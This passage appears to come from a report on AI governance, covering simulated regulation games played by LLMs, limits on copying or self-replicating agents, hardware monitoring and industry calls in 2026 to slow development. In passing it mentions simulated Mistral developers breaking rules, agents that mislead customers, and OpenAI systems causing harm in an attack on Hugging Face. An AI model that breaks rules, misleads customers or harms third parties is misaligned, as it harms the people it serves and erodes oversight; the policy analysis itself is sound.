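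An earlier study, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), had GPT-4o and Mistral Large play the game, with the same model playing users, developers and regulators. When the game lasted one round and users trusted only strict regulators, GPT-4o's players became more trusting and more compliant. But Mistral's users mostly refused to adopt, its developers broke the rules and its regulators did not enforce them. Because the two models' results contradict each other, the experiment cannot settle whether discerning users would keep real regulators strict.

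### Limits on copying

Unlike penalties and rewards, a limit on copying agents can work without anyone judging how the agents behave. Boudry supports one such limit, a ban on self-replicating agents. A milder rule would restrict how quickly firms can expand their use of a new agent.

In the earlier example, a fault took a year to appear, and by then unchecked agents had taken over more than half of the market. If a rule had stopped the ratio of unchecked to cautious agents from growing by more than 5 per cent a month, the unchecked share would still have been below 2 per cent when the fault appeared, and replacing those agents would have been cheap. But the rule would slow the spread of better agents just as much, and it would protect companies whose older agents were already widely used.

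A regulator would also have to count the copies of each agent. The lineage records that Rana and Singh propose would help with firms that cooperate. For other firms, it might be easier to monitor the hardware, since Alalawi and colleagues point out that computing infrastructure is easier to monitor and limit than software. Monitoring hardware works best for agents that need large data centres. A small model that people can download may run on ordinary computers, and its users can modify it without telling anyone.

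Even a well-enforced limit does not determine which agents people choose to copy, so firms could still pick the ones that mislead customers.

### Calls to slow development

Events in September 2026 partly tested the strategy of committing to safety if others do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Rediff reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct. Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, as Anthropic had committed to do.

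In Han and colleagues' model, a commitment works if others can detect a breach and punish it. The evaluators could help detect breaches. But Altman's specific promise was about access, not speed, and none of the statements Rediff reports includes a penalty for a company that races ahead. These statements are weak evidence that rivals can agree to slow down, because a company can welcome evaluators and endorse a slowdown in principle without giving up its competitive position.

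Pankit Desai, who runs the cybersecurity company Sequretek, told Rediff that he did not expect AI development to stop, because of business pressure and because China might go ahead if the United States stopped. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie thought that people who believed they could control the speed of development were deluding themselves. Agreements are also harder to maintain among more developers. If each developer independently had a 90 per cent chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them would keep it would be 59 per cent with five developers and 35 per cent with ten.

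OpenAI's shutdown after the attack on Hugging Face shows that a leading company can pause when its own systems have caused harm. The shutdown did not depend on any rival doing the same. Anthropic's revised policy, under which it would pause only if it had a significant lead, shows how reluctant a company can be to stop alone. An agreement to slow down together would reduce that reluctance, because each company could keep its position relative to the others.

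Customers could also make it easier for developers to slow down. Arun Ramchandran, chief executive of the engineering company QBurst, told Rediff that most businesses should use cheaper, less capable models for now. If they did, a developer that delayed its most powerful model would lose fewer sales to a rival that released its own.
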